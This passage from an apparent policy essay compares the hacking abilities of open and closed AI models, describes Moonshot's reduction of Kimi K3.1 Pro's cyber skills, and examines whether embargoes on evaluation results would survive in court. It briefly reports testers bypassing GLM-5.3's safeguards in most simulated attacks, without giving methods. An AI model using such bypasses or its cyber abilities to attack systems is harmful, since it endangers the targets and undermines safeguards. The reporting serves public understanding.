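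| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Behind the best public closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | The best at each time | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, November 4, 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

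The last two rows describe the same model, and the lag grew by 29 days between them because no better open model came out in that time. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that the gap also depends on the test, at roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Perhaps developers tune their models to the public tests, or the questions have leaked into the training data. In either case, the short gaps in the table may be somewhat underestimated.

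The forecasts have held up fairly well. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the security executive Alex Stamos expected it to take "something like six months" for open models to catch up at finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano and colleagues, who work at a competitor, put it in the same class as Mythos Preview because it can build complete attacks by itself. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, depending on the technique. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already argued in June that progress in open models made restricting access pointless. That goes a bit far, given how many vulnerabilities the defenders found in the meantime, but it does mean that any benefit from keeping a closed model's abilities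 secret has to come within a few months.

### What Moonshot published about Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next model shows that developers have little control over results in this field, including results about their own models. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro for download, Moonshot removed security-related material from two stages of the model's training. To measure the effect, the company gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, along with the source code and a short hint (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It counted a task as solved if the model ran its own code on the target within three attempts.

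*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%. Moonshot also published a score of 85.7% for an open model from its rival DeepSeek, which had no say in that decision.

The comparison was useful to the public because it showed that the precaution worked but didn't do very much. It may also have helped attackers slightly, since anyone who downloads the model now knows roughly how much ability they might recover by training it on security material again, though they would probably have tried that anyway.

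Moonshot justified the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other companies' models. It said it aims not to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A developer can apply this rule only if it knows how good the closed models are. If American companies stopped publishing their hacking scores, Moonshot would have to test those models itself, and they might refuse the tasks. It might then underestimate the frontier or overestimate it, and an overestimate would make its own releases easier to justify.

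The lag could also grow. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for comment. If the final rules covered downloadable models, China, the main source of strong open models, might stop supplying them, and secrecy about closed ones would last longer.

### Models that nobody outside can test

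Before a model is released, its developer controls who can test it. Universities need permission, and rivals cannot download the model. The nine French polling firms that agreed not to conduct exit polls had similar control over the source of results, but here only one firm has to agree. An embargo on results is therefore most likely to work at this stage, although word of Mythos Preview leaked before Anthropic had announced it.

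A developer can't be very sure that it alone has a dangerous ability, even if it controls its own model, because others may discover the same thing with theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the cryptographic weaknesses behind the December warning, using different unreleased models. Raschka points out that laboratories may also reach a given score with private models well before it appears on a public chart.

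This is also when outsiders depend most on the developer, since they have no other way to find out what is coming. Z.ai addressed this by publishing test results before releasing its model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) covered the announcement of GLM-5.3 on August 14, when the weights (the files needed to run the model) weren't yet public. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published two hacking scores, then spent two weeks on safety tests with vetted partners before letting people download the model. Two weeks isn't long, but it gave defenders some warning before attackers could get unrestricted copies.

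### Would a legal embargo survive in court?

Suppose a government made it a crime for anyone to publish, within 90 days, a result showing that a model had crossed a danger threshold. In the United States, this would be a prior restraint, and the two best-known cases on secret government information suggest that courts would strike it down.

In June 1971, the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of how the government made its decisions about Vietnam. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the Times and then the Washington Post. Temporary orders kept both papers from publishing the study for part of that month, while other newspapers printed parts of it. On June 30, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers, 6 to 3. Its unsigned opinion repeated that any prior restraint faces "a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity" and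 held that the government hadn't overcome it.

The justices wrote nine separate opinions, so there is no single test. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, accepted that publishing some of the documents would harm the country. He still voted against the government because he couldn't say that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

A headline about a model's hacking ability would almost certainly fall short of that standard. For the headline to lead to a hospital shutting down, a criminal would have to get access to the model, get around its safeguards, choose a target and succeed. A working attack on an unpatched device is different because, like the sailing date of a troopship, it is specific, it is dangerous for a limited time and voters don't need it.

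In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing that kind of technical secret. Howard Morland, an activist, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, and *The Progressive* wanted to print his article. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. In March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were mostly history, and saw no reason the public needed the technical details of a bomb to debate nuclear policy. He also worried that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could never be undone.

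The magazine appealed, but the appeals court never ruled. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who wasn't a party to the case, had put similar information in a letter to a senator. A small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter on September 16, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* then printed the article.

The judge's reasoning suggests that a narrow order against publishing a working attack might survive, at least briefly. But he had a statute that specifically covered nuclear secrets, and Congress has passed nothing comparable for AI evaluations in general, though an evaluator who got a nuclear bomb design out of a model might well come under the Atomic Energy Act. Even with that statute, and with the hydrogen bomb at issue, the restraint lasted only about six months before someone else's publication made it useless. Rival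 laboratories, foreign institutes or any of several thousand interested programmers could undermine an AI embargo in the same way.

Courts that use a proportionality test would have more room to uphold the 90-day ban. Preventing mass harm is a more important aim than preventing a misleading poll, and under the relaxed standard of proof in *Bryan*, a government could rely partly on logic. It would probably still fail to justify banning the headline, because it could have banned only the raw material. It also couldn't use the winning argument in *Bryan*, that the ban gave all voters the same information, because the 90-day ban would leave the developer and its chosen partners knowing more than everyone else.

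### Four ways to keep a result secret

All these rulings concern a state that bans others from publishing. None of the governments discussed here bans the publication of AI results as a class. The American rules under discussion for cryptography might come close if they became mandatory and let the NSA delay papers as well as see them before publication.

The poll rulings offer little help when a state withholds its own results. CAISI's silence about American models doesn't stop OpenAI, AISI or a newspaper from publishing. The relevant law is freedom of information, which has a list of exemptions and works slowly, as Protect Democracy's suit shows. A legislature can also order an agency to publish.

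An outside evaluator may stay silent because it signed a contract. Courts are far more willing to enforce a promise of silence than to impose silence on someone who never made one. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up the profits of a book about the fall of Saigon because he had published it without the review he had agreed to. It did so even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. So the "nondisclosure requirements" in the White House's testing program could matter more than any ban. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and a university that buys ordinary access to a released model hasn't promised the government anything, although the developer's terms of use may limit what it can test.

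Finally, a developer can choose not to publish its results, which is no more a prior restraint than a newspaper's decision to drop a story. Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 limit this choice, mostly from release day. A developer that thought such a law demanded too much could argue that the First Amendment also protects it from being made to speak.

Readers have little recourse in court when a company withholds information. Greek voters who wanted to read polls late in a campaign failed at the European Court of Human Rights, even though they could challenge a law that banned publication. A customer who wants to see Astra's transcripts would have a weaker claim, because no comparable law prevents OpenAI from releasing them.
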